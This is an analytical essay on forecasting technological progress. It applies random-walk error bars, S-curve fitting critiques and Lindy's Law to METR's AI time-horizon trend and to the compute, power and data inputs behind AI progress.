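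Extending either law without error bars can be expensive. In 2019 the developers of Sunrise Wind, an offshore wind farm near Rhode Island, agreed a price with New York State about six years before offshore construction was due to start. The cost of wind turbines had fallen by nearly 40% in the previous six years. Phenomenal World calculates that for such a project with a fixed price, construction costs 10% above plan would halve the investors' return. Costs stopped falling, interest rates rose, and in 2023 developers cancelled over 7 gigawatts of planned offshore wind, nearly as much as the world had installed the year before.

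### Why errors grow with time

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned Moore's law into a forecast with a range around it. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ

Here *y*ₜ is the natural logarithm of the cost in year *t*, and μ, the drift, is the average yearly change. The last term, *n*ₜ, is that year's shock, which averages zero over time and has a standard deviation of *K*, called the volatility. If *K* is 0.1, the cost in a typical year is about 10% above or below what the drift alone would give.

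A random-walk forecast starts from the latest price, even if that price is far from the line fitted to past data. Suppose a shortage pushes a price 20% above its trend. Someone who extends the fitted line assumes that the price will soon drop back to it. In a random walk, the 20% gap remains, and later shocks add to it or subtract from it.

To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond take the latest value of *y* and add τ times the drift, which they estimate by averaging the last *m* yearly changes. The variance of the error (the square of its standard deviation) is

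*K*² (τ + τ²/*m*)

The τ inside the brackets comes from τ future shocks, each with variance *K*². The shocks are independent, so their variances add. The τ²/*m* comes from error in the estimated drift. That estimate is an average of *m* noisy changes, so its variance is *K*²/*m*. This error recurs every year for τ years, which multiplies it by τ and its variance by τ².

With six yearly changes as data, the standard deviation of the forecast error is 1.1*K* one year ahead, 1.6*K* two years ahead and 5.2*K* ten years ahead. Future shocks and error in the estimated slope contribute equally when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data go back (τ = *m*). Beyond that, a wrong slope is the larger risk.

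The forecaster also has to estimate *K* from the same few changes, and may underestimate it. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond replace the normal distribution with Student's *t* distribution, which has fatter tails when data are scarce.

### Forecasting the past

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means making forecasts from past dates and comparing them with what happened. They used cost records for 53 technologies, including transistors, beer and DNA sequencing. At each possible date, they used only the previous five yearly changes to forecast the cost in every later year of the record, up to 20 years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts in total.

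A 30% forecast error is small for DNA sequencing, whose cost is very volatile, but large for milk. The paper therefore divided each error by the technology's estimated volatility and by √(τ + τ²/*m*). If the model is right, the rescaled errors should follow the same distribution for every technology and forecast horizon. They nearly did, and forecast errors grew with the horizon at about the predicted rate.

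The average squared errors were also about twice as big as the formula predicts. This seems to be because good and bad years come in runs, so shocks add up faster than independent ones would. Farmer and Lafond added a correlation between each year's shock and the next, and chose its strength (0.63, where zero means no correlation) to match the errors. Because of that choice, the match in overall size proves little. It is more impressive that the same number worked at nearly all of the 20 forecasting distances.

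Farmer and Lafond then forecast the price of solar panels, which was 82 cents per watt in 2013 and had been falling by about 10% a year with a volatility of 0.15. The median forecast for 2030 is 15 cents, in 2013 money. They put the chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. By their formula, the 90% prediction interval runs from about 3 cents to 82 cents, even with 33 yearly changes as data.

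Lafond and colleagues later did the same for Wright's law, using 51 of the 53 technologies, and again found errors of about the size their formula predicted. But they gave each forecast the true figures for future production. A real forecaster has to guess those, which adds error the test left out.

### Which technologies got into the sample

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs showed no statistically significant improvement. The 13 included crude oil, petrol, corn and sugar, as well as nuclear power, whose cost in their data had risen by about 13% a year. They were open about excluding these, which they did because they wanted to study technologies that improve.

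But the hindcasts included only technologies that improved over their whole record, including the years being forecast. In the late 1960s, planners expected nuclear power to get cheaper, and they couldn't have known whether it would later fail a significance test for improvement. The hindcasts therefore show how well trends continue among technologies that turned out to improve. A forecaster with a new technology doesn't know whether it belongs in that group.

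An earlier filter had already skewed the data in the same direction. Nagy and colleagues used any data they could find that covered cost and production for at least ten years without a gap, which would exclude most products that failed early. Lafond and colleagues drew on published experience curves and warn that their data probably have a "strong sample bias". Most technologies don't follow Wright's law, according to Our World in Data, which gives bicycles, fridges and coal power plants as examples.

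The sample is also lopsided. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals. Many of their records come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book, so they end just before the oil shock of 1973 raised the cost of making plastics. Long records also produce far more forecasts than short ones. Under the hindcast's rules, the 79-year record for American milk supplies 1,270 of the 6,391 forecasts, or about one in five.

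Farmer and Lafond checked for this kind of imbalance, and their results hardly changed when they gave every technology equal weight or removed half the technologies at random. This rules out milk, or any other single record, as the explanation for the result. But the checks can't correct a bias that all the records share, because technologies missing from the dataset are also missing from every random half.

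The later studies are not independent confirmation either, because they mostly use the same data, the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, and many of the same people wrote them. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025), a review of the field, largely covers a decade's work at one Oxford institute. The hindcasts are good evidence of how quickly errors grow while a technology keeps improving, but much weaker evidence of how likely it is to keep improving.

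### When the rate itself changes

The random walk has a constant drift, so it doesn't allow for structural breaks, which are lasting changes in the rate of improvement. Some of the 53 technologies had such breaks, and the results include the errors these caused. Farmer and Lafond conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. But more than 11 years ahead, costs tended to fall more slowly than forecast.

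In *The paradox of faster learning and slower cost reduction as technologies mature*, Wang, Jakhmola and colleagues looked for breaks directly by dividing each technology's growth into formative, accelerating and steady phases and comparing its progress across them. They measured both the fall in cost per doubling of production (the learning rate) and the fall in cost per year.

| Change of phase | Learning rate rose | Yearly cost reduction sped up |
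|---|---|---|
| Formative to accelerating | 35 of 49 cases | 25 of 51 cases |
| Accelerating to steady | 10 of 17 cases | 6 of 19 cases |

These results are compatible because production takes longer to double once sales growth slows. If production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by 10.6% a year. If production doubles every four years and each doubling cuts the cost by 25%, the cost falls by only 6.9% a year. A forecaster who extended the earlier yearly trend of a maturing technology would therefore overestimate how fast its cost will fall, even though each doubling now cuts the cost by more.

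The evidence for that late slowdown is thin. If speeding up and slowing down were equally likely, we would see six or fewer of 19 cases speed up about 8% of the time. Seventeen of the 19 cases are records from single countries or regions, and the only two global records both sped up. Still, the direction agrees with the long-range errors Farmer and Lafond found.

Error bars don't cover the possibility that the formula has the wrong shape. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) argues this about electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water. Their parts may get cheaper for different reasons, so even a well-estimated single learning rate for the whole machine can mislead.

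More realistic formulas can also give wide ranges. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) forecasts how much energy solar panels will supply, using a formula in which growth eventually levels off. Its 90% interval for 2050 runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a 16-fold range. The median, about 85, roughly equals all the useful energy the world consumes today.

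### A range for AI's time horizon

The same method works for a quantity that grows, and we can use it to estimate how far METR's time horizon might grow in two years. METR's original series runs from 2019 to November 2025, which gives about six yearly changes, and the horizon doubled about every seven months over that period.

1. **The median.** A seven-month doubling time means that the logarithm of the horizon rises by ln 2 × 12/7 = 1.19 a year, or 2.38 in two years. Since e^2.38 is 10.8, the median forecast is roughly 11-fold growth.
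2. **The volatility.** Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also more erratic. Their straight-line fit is *K* = 0.02 + 0.76 × the yearly rate of improvement, which gives 0.92 for a rate of 1.19.
3. **The error.** With τ = 2 and *m* = 6, the standard deviation of the error is 0.92 × √(2 + 4/6) = 1.51.
4. **The interval.** Six changes call for a *t* distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has 90% of its probability within 2.015 standard deviations of the middle. That is 3.04 either side of 2.38, or from −0.66 to 5.41. Converted back from logarithms, the horizon ends up between 0.5 and 225 times its starting value.

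Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes in late 2025. The forecast for two years later has a median of about 52 hours and a 90% interval from two and a half hours to more than six months of full-time work. Using a normal distribution would narrow the interval to between 0.9 and 128 times the starting value. Allowing good and bad years to come in runs, which is needed to fit Farmer and Lafond's data, would widen it to between about 0.3 and 400 times.

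The bottom of the range makes no sense for this measure. Taken literally, the forecast gives a 9% chance that the best AI system in two years will have a shorter horizon than the best one now. Although a product's cost can rise, the record horizon can't fall unless METR re-measures the model that set it.

The volatility estimate is also doubtful, because AI has improved faster than any technology in the data used for the fit. The fastest of those was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell at a rate of 0.84 a year, halving about every ten months. AI's time horizon has grown about 40% faster. Only five of the 53 technologies improved at more than about 0.12 a year, so the upper end of the fitted line depends on very few points. Farmer and Lafond also fitted a curve to the same data, which gives a volatility of only 0.57 at AI's rate.

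METR's own data suggest an even lower volatility. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) note that METR's trend line has an R² of 0.98, so it accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Because the horizon grew more than a thousandfold in six years, an R² of 0.98 still leaves typical misses of about a third. If the models were spread evenly over those years, a random walk with a volatility of roughly 0.45 would stay about that close to its best-fitting line.

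The median is 11-fold growth in every row of this table, and only the volatility changes.

| Volatility *K* | Where it comes from | 90% interval for growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | Farmer and Lafond's straight-line fit | 0.5 to 225 times |
| 0.57 | Their curved fit | 1.6 to 71 times |
| 0.45 | Rough estimate from METR's scatter | 2.4 to 47 times |
| 0.20 | Assumed, for comparison | 5.6 to 21 times |

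Later measurements allow a rough check. On METR's revised tasks, GPT-5 had a horizon of about three and a half hours in August 2025. Fifteen months later, METR put GPT-6 Astra at about a work week, or roughly 11 times as long. A seven-month doubling time predicts 4.4-fold growth over 15 months. The upper end of the 90% interval for that period would have been 7.2-fold with a volatility of 0.20, too low to include the result, and 13.5-fold with a volatility of 0.45, high enough to include it. METR added longer tasks between the two measurements, and a single result can't establish the volatility, but this one counts against the narrowest interval.

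Forecasters often publish bands that leave out most of this uncertainty. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend to the dates when AI's horizon would reach a workday, a workweek, a workmonth and a workyear. To get a range, it refits the line 10,000 times, each time to a random sample of the models in the data. The range shows how much the slope depends on which models happen to be in the data, but it doesn't account for future shocks or, as the paper notes, the uncertainty in METR's choice of tasks.

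Uncertainty about the slope alone gives a much narrower range. Over two years, METR's 131-day doubling time (107 to 161 days) gives 48-fold growth (23-fold to 113-fold). The top of that range is about five times the bottom, compared with about 19 times in the table's row for a volatility of 0.45.

An error in measuring the latest model shifts both the starting point of a forecast and its slope, because the average of the yearly changes depends only on the first and last values. The values in between cancel out. In its revised estimates, METR (2026) put the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 at 2.3 times the central figure. If the true horizon was at that limit, a two-year forecast based on the central figure is too low by a factor of about three.

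Starting METR's trend in 2023 instead of 2019 raises the median from 11-fold to 48-fold, just above the top of the 90% interval for a volatility of 0.45. A forecaster who thinks either period could be the better guide should make both forecasts and give each a probability, because error bars around one trend line don't include the chance that the other is right.

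## Testing whether a trend is bending

Error bars around a trend line allow for random variation in the data, but not for a line of the wrong shape. If AI's time horizon is following an S-curve, a forecast of steady exponential growth will eventually be far too high, however carefully the forecaster calculated the error bars. The logistic formula shows how hard it is to spot the bend early.

### How big the early gap is

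The logistic curve is

*y* = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

where *y* is the quantity at time *t*, *L* is the ceiling, *t*₀ is the inflection point and *k* is the growth rate at the start. Long before *t*₀, the curve is almost identical to the exponential

*E* = *L* e^(*k*(*t* − *t*₀))

Dividing the first by the second gives *y*/*E* = 1 − *y*/*L*, which rearranges to

(*E* − *y*) / *E* = *y* / *L*

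So the curve falls below its starting exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. At 10% of the ceiling, it is 10% below the exponential.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) writes logistic growth as exponential growth minus a small quadratic term, so that *y* grows at *ky* − *ky*²/*L* per unit of time, where *L* is the ceiling. Dividing by *y* gives a percentage growth rate of *k*(1 − *y*/*L*). At 10% of the ceiling, the growth rate is therefore 10% lower, and a doubling time that started at seven months has lengthened to 7.8 months. The error range on METR's 131-day doubling time would easily hide a change that small.

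Someone who could detect a 10% gap from the trend line would have a little over three doubling times' warning before the inflection point. But METR's measurements typically miss the trend line by about a third. The gap doesn't grow that large until the quantity reaches a third of its ceiling, when the inflection point is one doubling time away.

Even this much warning depends on the curve being logistic. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes an S-curve that grows as a pure exponential until it reaches half its ceiling and only then starts to slow. Before that point, even perfect measurements would contain no information about the ceiling. The paper also describes simulations of two epidemics, each in a population of two groups with different immunity and incubation periods. The case counts matched for 18 days and then diverged sharply, so any forecast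 made from the first 18 days should have been the same for both.

### An S-curve fitted to AI's time horizon

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data did not support exponential growth. METR had reported that fitting a logistic curve put the inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to newer data, which consisted of METR's original horizons for 15 frontier models from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). Their inflection point was June 6, 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

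Their S-curve also seemed to fit far better, with a mean squared error of 27 squared minutes, against 340 for METR's exponential. Typical misses were therefore about 5 minutes for the S-curve and 18 for the exponential.

Most of that difference comes from measuring errors in minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 173 minutes, so a curve that misses it by 10% is off by 17 minutes, which adds about 300 to the sum of squares. The first version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes, so a curve that puts it at twice that is off by only 5.4 minutes, which adds 29. If errors are measured in logarithms, which give equal weight to equal percentage errors, the GPT-4 miss adds about 50 times as much to the sum as the other miss, instead of a tenth as much.

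A fit in minutes therefore follows the newest models closely and is barely affected by the rest. Refitting the same formula to METR's published horizons gives GPT-4 a horizon of roughly 20 seconds, which is too low by a factor of more than ten, yet this adds very little to the error score. METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, so it was bound to do badly on a score in minutes. If the exponential is also fitted to minimise errors in minutes, its score drops from 340 to roughly 80. The S-curve still has a lower score, 27, but it has three adjustable numbers while the exponential has two, and both scores come from the data used to fit the curves.

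Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair for both reasons. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they aren't offering a rigorous forecast. The version for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, keeps that caveat but has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, which is stronger than the analysis can support. The abstract also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts, and that is much easier to agree with.

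### What the next models scored

The refit puts the ceiling at about 210 minutes, or three and a half hours. METR had published a higher estimate, 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, in December 2025, almost seven weeks before the date on the paper. That estimate alone couldn't disprove the ceiling, because its confidence interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes included 210.

The next results settled it. METR added GPT-5.2, at about six hours, on the date of the paper. Sixteen days later it added Claude Opus 4.6, and Lee gives its horizon as 12 hours, with an interval that starts at 5 hours, well above the supposed ceiling. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview followed in May, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. These figures are noisy, and the test was running out of hard tasks. In March METR (2026) corrected a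 modelling mistake and cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, but a correction of that size could not bring 12 hours down to three and a half.

Extended to February 2026, METR's long-run exponential through the same 15 models gives a horizon of about three hours, and so does the S-curve. Both were too low by a factor of four. Astral Codex Ten's account of this episode, as an exponential trend outlasting people who thought it was about to bend, is therefore only half right.

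The steeper exponential did better. Doubling every 131 days from the revised figure of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 gives about eight hours by the time of Claude Opus 4.6, which is inside METR's interval for that model. The later models' results therefore ruled out a ceiling at 210 minutes, but they also counted against the seven-month trend that the S-curve was meant to replace.

### Several S-curves multiplied together

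In a second argument, which doesn't depend on that one ceiling, Ge and colleagues suggest that AI's progress may combine several technologies, each on its own S-curve, so that a new one takes over as an old one levels off. In their model, a system's time horizon is the ability of the base model multiplied by a boost from reasoning. Their fit puts the inflection point for base models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026.

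They also proved a theorem about the product of *n* logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. Suppose each curve grows at a rate of 1 before levelling off. Multiplying quantities adds their growth rates, so the product initially grows at a rate of *n*. Soon after each curve passes its inflection point, it stops contributing and the total rate drops by about 1. With five curves, the rate goes from 5 to 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the product levels off after the last inflection point.

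The theorem gives little support to people who use stacked S-curves to explain how a long exponential can come from short-lived technologies. If a fixed set of curves all start growing at the outset, their product grows at a steady rate only until the first one bends. After that its growth keeps slowing, and its line on a logarithmic graph keeps getting flatter. To keep the line straight, new technologies have to start contributing as old ones fade, and to steepen it, they have to arrive faster than that.

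METR's line has steepened since 2024, so if the stacking idea is right, at least one new curve has been added. Ge and colleagues allow for this in their fitted model, where reasoning contributes nothing until a system has been trained for it. They conclude that progress will level off unless there are more breakthroughs on the scale of reasoning, and that only someone who knows the field can judge whether to expect them. This is a sensible way to frame the question, but it leaves the forecast almost entirely to that judgment. Their fitted model predicted that growth would tail off from about July 2026, and METR's figure of about a work week for GPT-6 Astra in November shows no sign of that.

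### Why fitted ceilings come out too low

METR gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve. The first is that it is a "poor fit" because nothing suggests that growth is slowing. That isn't quite right, since a logistic curve with a distant enough ceiling looks the same as an exponential and fits equally well. The second, much better reason is that data from the left side of the curve hardly constrain the ceiling, so tiny differences in the data can change the estimated ceiling enormously. *Trying to fit a logistic curve* (Cook, 2025) reaches the same conclusion using made-up data, finding that a fit to points only from before the inflection point may fail completely or have very wide errors.

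The errors also lean in one direction. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, simulated thousands of logistic curves with a known ceiling, added noise, and fitted each one using only its early part. When the data reached 5% of the true ceiling, the results were:

| Fitting method | Median fitted ceiling | Middle half of the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the type of noise | 0.4 of the true one | 0.2 to 0.55 |
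| Non-linear least squares, which minimises squared errors in the raw values | 0.7 of the true one | 0.2 to 20 |

The bias lasted until the data covered 30–40% of the way to the ceiling. Estimates of the starting growth rate were about right throughout.

Early on, a low ceiling with fast growth produces almost the same curve as a high ceiling with slower growth, so the data can't separate them. A fit with too low a ceiling can still match the past well if it has slightly faster growth and an earlier inflection point, and its errors appear only later. In the simulations, the true inflection point was 10 years away, but in the typical fit it was 7 years away.

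Ge and colleagues got their S-curve from the second method in the table. Their fit put the newest model at about 80% of the ceiling. Such estimates are normally reliable at that stage, but the 80% figure came from the same fit, so it isn't evidence that the fit is reliable. Sandberg and colleagues make this point about a published rule of thumb that forecasts become reliable once a quantity passes a third of its ceiling. The rule is useful only if the ceiling is known from somewhere else, as when the size of a population limits how many people a disease can infect.

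They also collected real forecasts that failed. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and others have been predicting an imminent peak ever since, while production kept rising. A paper from July 2020 used a logistic model to forecast that Covid-19 would peak that October and infect 14.12 million people in total. A year later, the count was at least ten times that. In most such cases, the fitted inflection point is close to the date of the forecast, and the fitted ceiling is about twice the level at that time.

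Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling fitted before the inflection point as a lower bound, so long as whatever slows the growth builds up gradually. If it acts strongly from early on, the estimate is more like an upper bound. They also pass on the forecaster Theodore Modis's tip to fit the curve several times with different weights on the data and keep the highest ceiling.

Wagenvoort tried to remove the bias by simulating curves with the growth rate and noise estimated from the real data, measuring how far the fitted ceilings fell below the true ones, and scaling up the real estimate to match. This worked well on simulated curves with little noise. For electric cars' share of sales, with 15 yearly figures and much more noise, Wagenvoort says it is hard to know whether the correction is valid. METR's frontier series had 15 models and similar noise, so correcting its ceiling would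 be equally doubtful.

S-curve forecasts can be much more accurate when they use data from other technologies. Wagenvoort and colleagues compared the growth of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that the curves had very similar shapes. Forecasts based on that shared shape had central estimates that were usually within a factor of two, even decades ahead and starting from 5% of the ceiling. This is encouraging for AI forecasting, but the method is hard to apply there. The sample includes only technologies that completed their S-curves, which excludes any that failed halfway or are still taking off. The curves also measure how widely people used a technology, and nobody has a similar collection for how *capable* technologies became.

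### Ways to misread a bend

Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, argues that problems with S-curves usually come from how people interpret them. Tankwa groups the errors under six headings: level, stage, object, purpose, interpretation and horizon. Overconfident curve-fitting is especially likely when a technology is in its early, formative phase.

A common error is to confuse a total with its yearly increase. If the number of people using AI follows a logistic curve, new users per year will peak when half of the eventual users have joined. Soon after that, journalists could correctly report that sign-ups are falling, even though the total will still almost double.

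Another mistake is to confuse absolute growth with percentage growth. As a logistic curve rises from 10% to 50% of its ceiling, its absolute growth speeds up while its percentage growth slows down, so two people could correctly describe the same series as "still accelerating" and "already slowing". Ge and colleagues describe recent progress as the straight, middle part of an S-curve, meaning that horizons grew by a similar number of minutes each month. METR's logarithmic chart shows no clear slowdown over the same months.

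Tankwa also warns against treating an S-curve as a cause. Many technologies have followed this pattern, but fitting a curve to it doesn't explain why growth would stop. Nothing about tasks of three and a half hours suggested that AI would get stuck there. A ceiling based only on a curve fit, without a mechanism, deserves very little weight.

The scale used to measure a trend can also make it bend. If AI's ability improves at a constant rate, the length of task it can manage will rise quickly between 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly increases with length. It will then rise more slowly, so a chart in minutes would bend at around half an hour even though the technology hadn't changed. METR's regression smooths over this range, so its chart doesn't show the bend, but a corrected version would.

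### Bends that go upwards

The latest evidence suggests that the trend is bending upward. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, in METR's study of Anthropic's internal data, the company's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The whole interval is above 1, so random scatter is unlikely to explain the faster rise.

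The result also depends on what is compared. METR warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. Naam points out that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with competitors. A company that starts behind can improve at an increasing rate while the best AI available keeps improving at the same pace.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI, recursive self-improvement, means AI speeding up its own development), Zvi concedes that public models alone could also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. A jump raises the trend line once, while a structural break changes its slope, so their forecasts differ widely after a few years. Telling them apart requires several models from after the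 jump. METR included some that Anthropic hadn't released, which raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

An analyst looking for a break also has to decide when it happened. The usual 5% risk of a false alarm applies only if the analyst picked the date before looking at the data. An analyst who tries every possible date and keeps the most striking one will find breaks in pure noise much more than 5% of the time.

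### When nobody knows the cause

Astral Codex Ten's fallback for a trend that nobody understands, Lindy's Law, avoids curve-fitting altogether. It assumes that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. Suppose the trend has lasted *T* years. It will end within another *s* years only if we are already more than *T*/(*T* + *s*) of the way through, and for a random moment the chance of that is

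*s* / (*T* + *s*)

With *T* = 7 and *s* = 2, this is 2/9, which is the essay's 22%. Setting *s* equal to *T* gives 50%, so the essay's median is another seven years.

The answer depends on the start date chosen for the trend. Astral Codex Ten dates the trend from 2019 and calls that choice somewhat arbitrary. A 2012 start is just as reasonable, because that year a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the current wave of deep learning.

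| Trend dated from | Age in 2026 | Chance it changes within 2 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, the image-recognition result | 14 years | 13% | 26% |
| 2017, the essay's date for the first GPT model | 9 years | 18% | 36% |
| 2019, the era of scaling up | 7 years | 22% | 42% |
| 2024, the first reasoning model | 2 years | 50% | 71% |
| Late 2025, Anthropic's speed-up | 1 year | 67% | 83% |

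The rule's answers for the next two years range from 13% to 67% because the rows refer to different trends. Neural networks have been improving at an impressive pace since 2012, so that is a suitable starting date for the claim that AI will keep improving substantially. A forecast that AI will improve *at the present rate* has to start from when that rate began, one or two years ago. By this reasoning, the broad claim is fairly safe and the precise one is about as likely as not to fail within two years, although it could fail because progress gets faster.

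The rule also assumes that we are observing the trend at a random moment, which is doubtful, because people tend to ask whether a trend will last when something has made them suspicious of it. In 1965, after the aircraft speed record had climbed steeply for 20 years, the rule would have given a 9% chance of the trend ending within two years, when in fact it had already ended. This case is famous because the trend stopped, so we can't use it to estimate how often the rule fails. But anyone who had followed the cancelled bomber programme would have given a much higher figure than 9%.

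Sandberg and colleagues accept a version of astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's rule for guessing when an S-curve will reach its inflection point, but they advise caution and cite critiques by the physicist Carlton Caves. They reject the same reasoning for guessing how high the curve will go, because an S-curve spends most of its life near the bottom or the top, and a random moment is least likely to fall about halfway up. Astral Codex Ten expresses uncertainty about what the rule's mathematical assumption would mean for AI.

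### Setting the test in advance

A better test is to fit each curve to models released before a chosen date, use it to forecast the later ones, and score the errors in logarithms so that the newest models don't dominate. The test described above used METR's data up to November 2025 to forecast the result for Claude Opus 4.6. The S-curve and the seven-month exponential both missed by a factor of four, and the 131-day exponential missed by a factor of 1.5. This is one test on one noisy measurement, so it should make a forecaster more confident in the 131-day exponential without ruling out the others.

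With so few models, several curves will usually remain plausible. Publishing all of them, with a probability for each, is more honest than picking the one with the smallest error. A forecaster might give the recent exponential, the older and slower one, and an S-curve whose ceiling comes from a named constraint. If the curves give similar values for next year but different ones for 2030, readers can see that they should rely more on the forecast for next year.

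The forecaster should then write down, before the next results arrive, what would count as a bend. METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra in November 2026 was about a work week, or 40 hours. At one doubling every 131 days, it would reach about 280 hours a year later. For a range around that, we can use Farmer and Lafond's error formula with four years of data behind the growth rate and a volatility of 0.45, the rough estimate from METR's scatter. The standard deviation of the error, in logarithms, is 0.50 after one year and 0.78 after two. Because the volatility estimate comes from only six yearly changes, we again use the *t* distribution with five degrees of freedom, so the 90% interval extends 2.015 standard deviations either side of the median. The interval's lower end is about 100 hours after one year and 400 hours after two. If the best model scores below that, the trend has probably bent, with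 a 5% risk of a false alarm.

The table shows which changes this test would catch. Both S-curves start out doubling every 131 days.

| What really happens | November 2027 | Below 100 hours? | November 2028 | Below 400 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 131 days | 280 hours | No | 1,900 hours | No |
| Doubling every seven months | 130 hours | No | 430 hours | No |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 400 hours | 170 hours | No | 340 hours | Yes |
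| S-curve with a ceiling of 120 hours | 90 hours | Yes | 115 hours | Yes |
| No further progress | 40 hours | Yes | 40 hours | Yes |

With one year of data, the test would detect a ceiling only if it was within about three and a half times the present level. With two years, it would detect one within about twelve times. Even after two years, it would probably miss a return to the old seven-month pace, although the forecast would by then be too high by a factor of more than four. Finding no sign of slowing is therefore weak evidence that the trend is holding after one year, and somewhat better evidence after two.

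The starting figure of 40 hours is uncertain, so the criterion is better stated as a multiple. Growth of less than 2.5-fold in one year, or less than tenfold in two, would count as a downward bend. METR would have to test the old and new models on the same tasks and with the same analysis, because it has found that these choices affect its results more as it runs out of sufficiently hard tasks. The forecaster can also set an upper limit, so that growth of more than about 19-fold in a year would count as an upward bend.

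## Checking what drives the trend and what could stop it

METR's scores show a slowdown only after it has begun, perhaps two years later. Anyone who wants an earlier warning has to look at the inputs to AI progress: the computing power companies use to train models, the data the models learn from, the efficiency of the training methods, and the help AI now gives researchers.

### How much each input contributes

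Forecasters usually combine computing power, or compute, with efficiency by multiplying them. Suppose companies put four times as much compute into their largest training runs each year, and better methods make each unit of compute three times as productive. Their *effective compute*, the amount they would have needed with the old methods, then grows 4 × 3 = 12-fold a year. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which gives each input a share of the growth:

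ln 12 = ln 4 + ln 3, or 2.485 = 1.386 + 1.099

If compute stopped growing and efficiency kept improving as before, the exponential growth rate of effective compute would fall to about 44% of its previous value. If the growth of METR's time horizon slowed in proportion, its doubling time would lengthen from 131 days to about 296. The horizon would still grow five- or sixfold over two years, instead of 48-fold.

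The figures of four and three are rounded. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the combined computing power of the world's AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In 2024 its researchers estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3.

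| Compute grows | Efficiency grows | Effective compute grows | Share of the rate left if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 12-fold | 44% |
| 5-fold | 2.8-fold | 14-fold | 39% |
| 3.3-fold | 2.8-fold | 9-fold | 46% |
| 5-fold | 1.8-fold | 9-fold | 27% |
| 3.3-fold | 5.3-fold | 17-fold | 58% |

For the long run, 3.3 is a safer growth figure for compute than 5. Training compute can grow faster than the world's supply of chips only if training runs use a larger share of the chips or last longer, and neither trend can continue for many years.

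### What each input could run into

The estimates below come mostly from Epoch AI. An operation is a single addition or multiplication, and a token is a word or part of a word.

| Input | Recent growth per year | Estimated limit | When it might bind | Possible substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 3.3-fold (world total) | A training run of about 9 × 10²⁹ operations in 2030 | 2030 or soon after | Longer runs, or fewer chips for serving customers |
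| Electric power | About double (largest runs) | A training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations in 2030 | 2029 | On-site gas turbines, training across several sites, thriftier chips |
| Money | 2.4-fold (cost of the largest runs) | What investors and customers will pay | Within a few years, unless revenue keeps multiplying | Cheaper chips and better methods |
| Public human-written text | About threefold (largest datasets) | About 300 trillion tokens | 2026 to 2032 | Text written by AI, practice problems, reading the same text again |
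| Efficiency | 2.8-fold | Unknown | Sooner if compute stalls | More research by AI |
| AI's help with research | No agreed measure | The share of the work that still needs people | Unknown | AI that needs less supervision |

We can use the size of a recent training run to estimate when runs would reach the power limit. The largest run that Epoch AI had estimated by mid-2025, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The power limit is 400 times that. Training runs would reach it in 3.7 years if they grew fivefold a year, and in 4.3 years if they grew fourfold.

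The limit is soft, though, because Epoch AI's August 2024 figure is for the electricity a company could probably secure by 2030. A year later, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute projected that the largest training run of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, as much as several large nuclear reactors produce. In December 2025, Epoch AI's staff argued that power was unlikely to slow American AI much because it makes up only about a tenth of the cost of running an AI data centre. A company that has already bought the chips can therefore afford to pay double for electricity.

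### The data shortage that keeps moving

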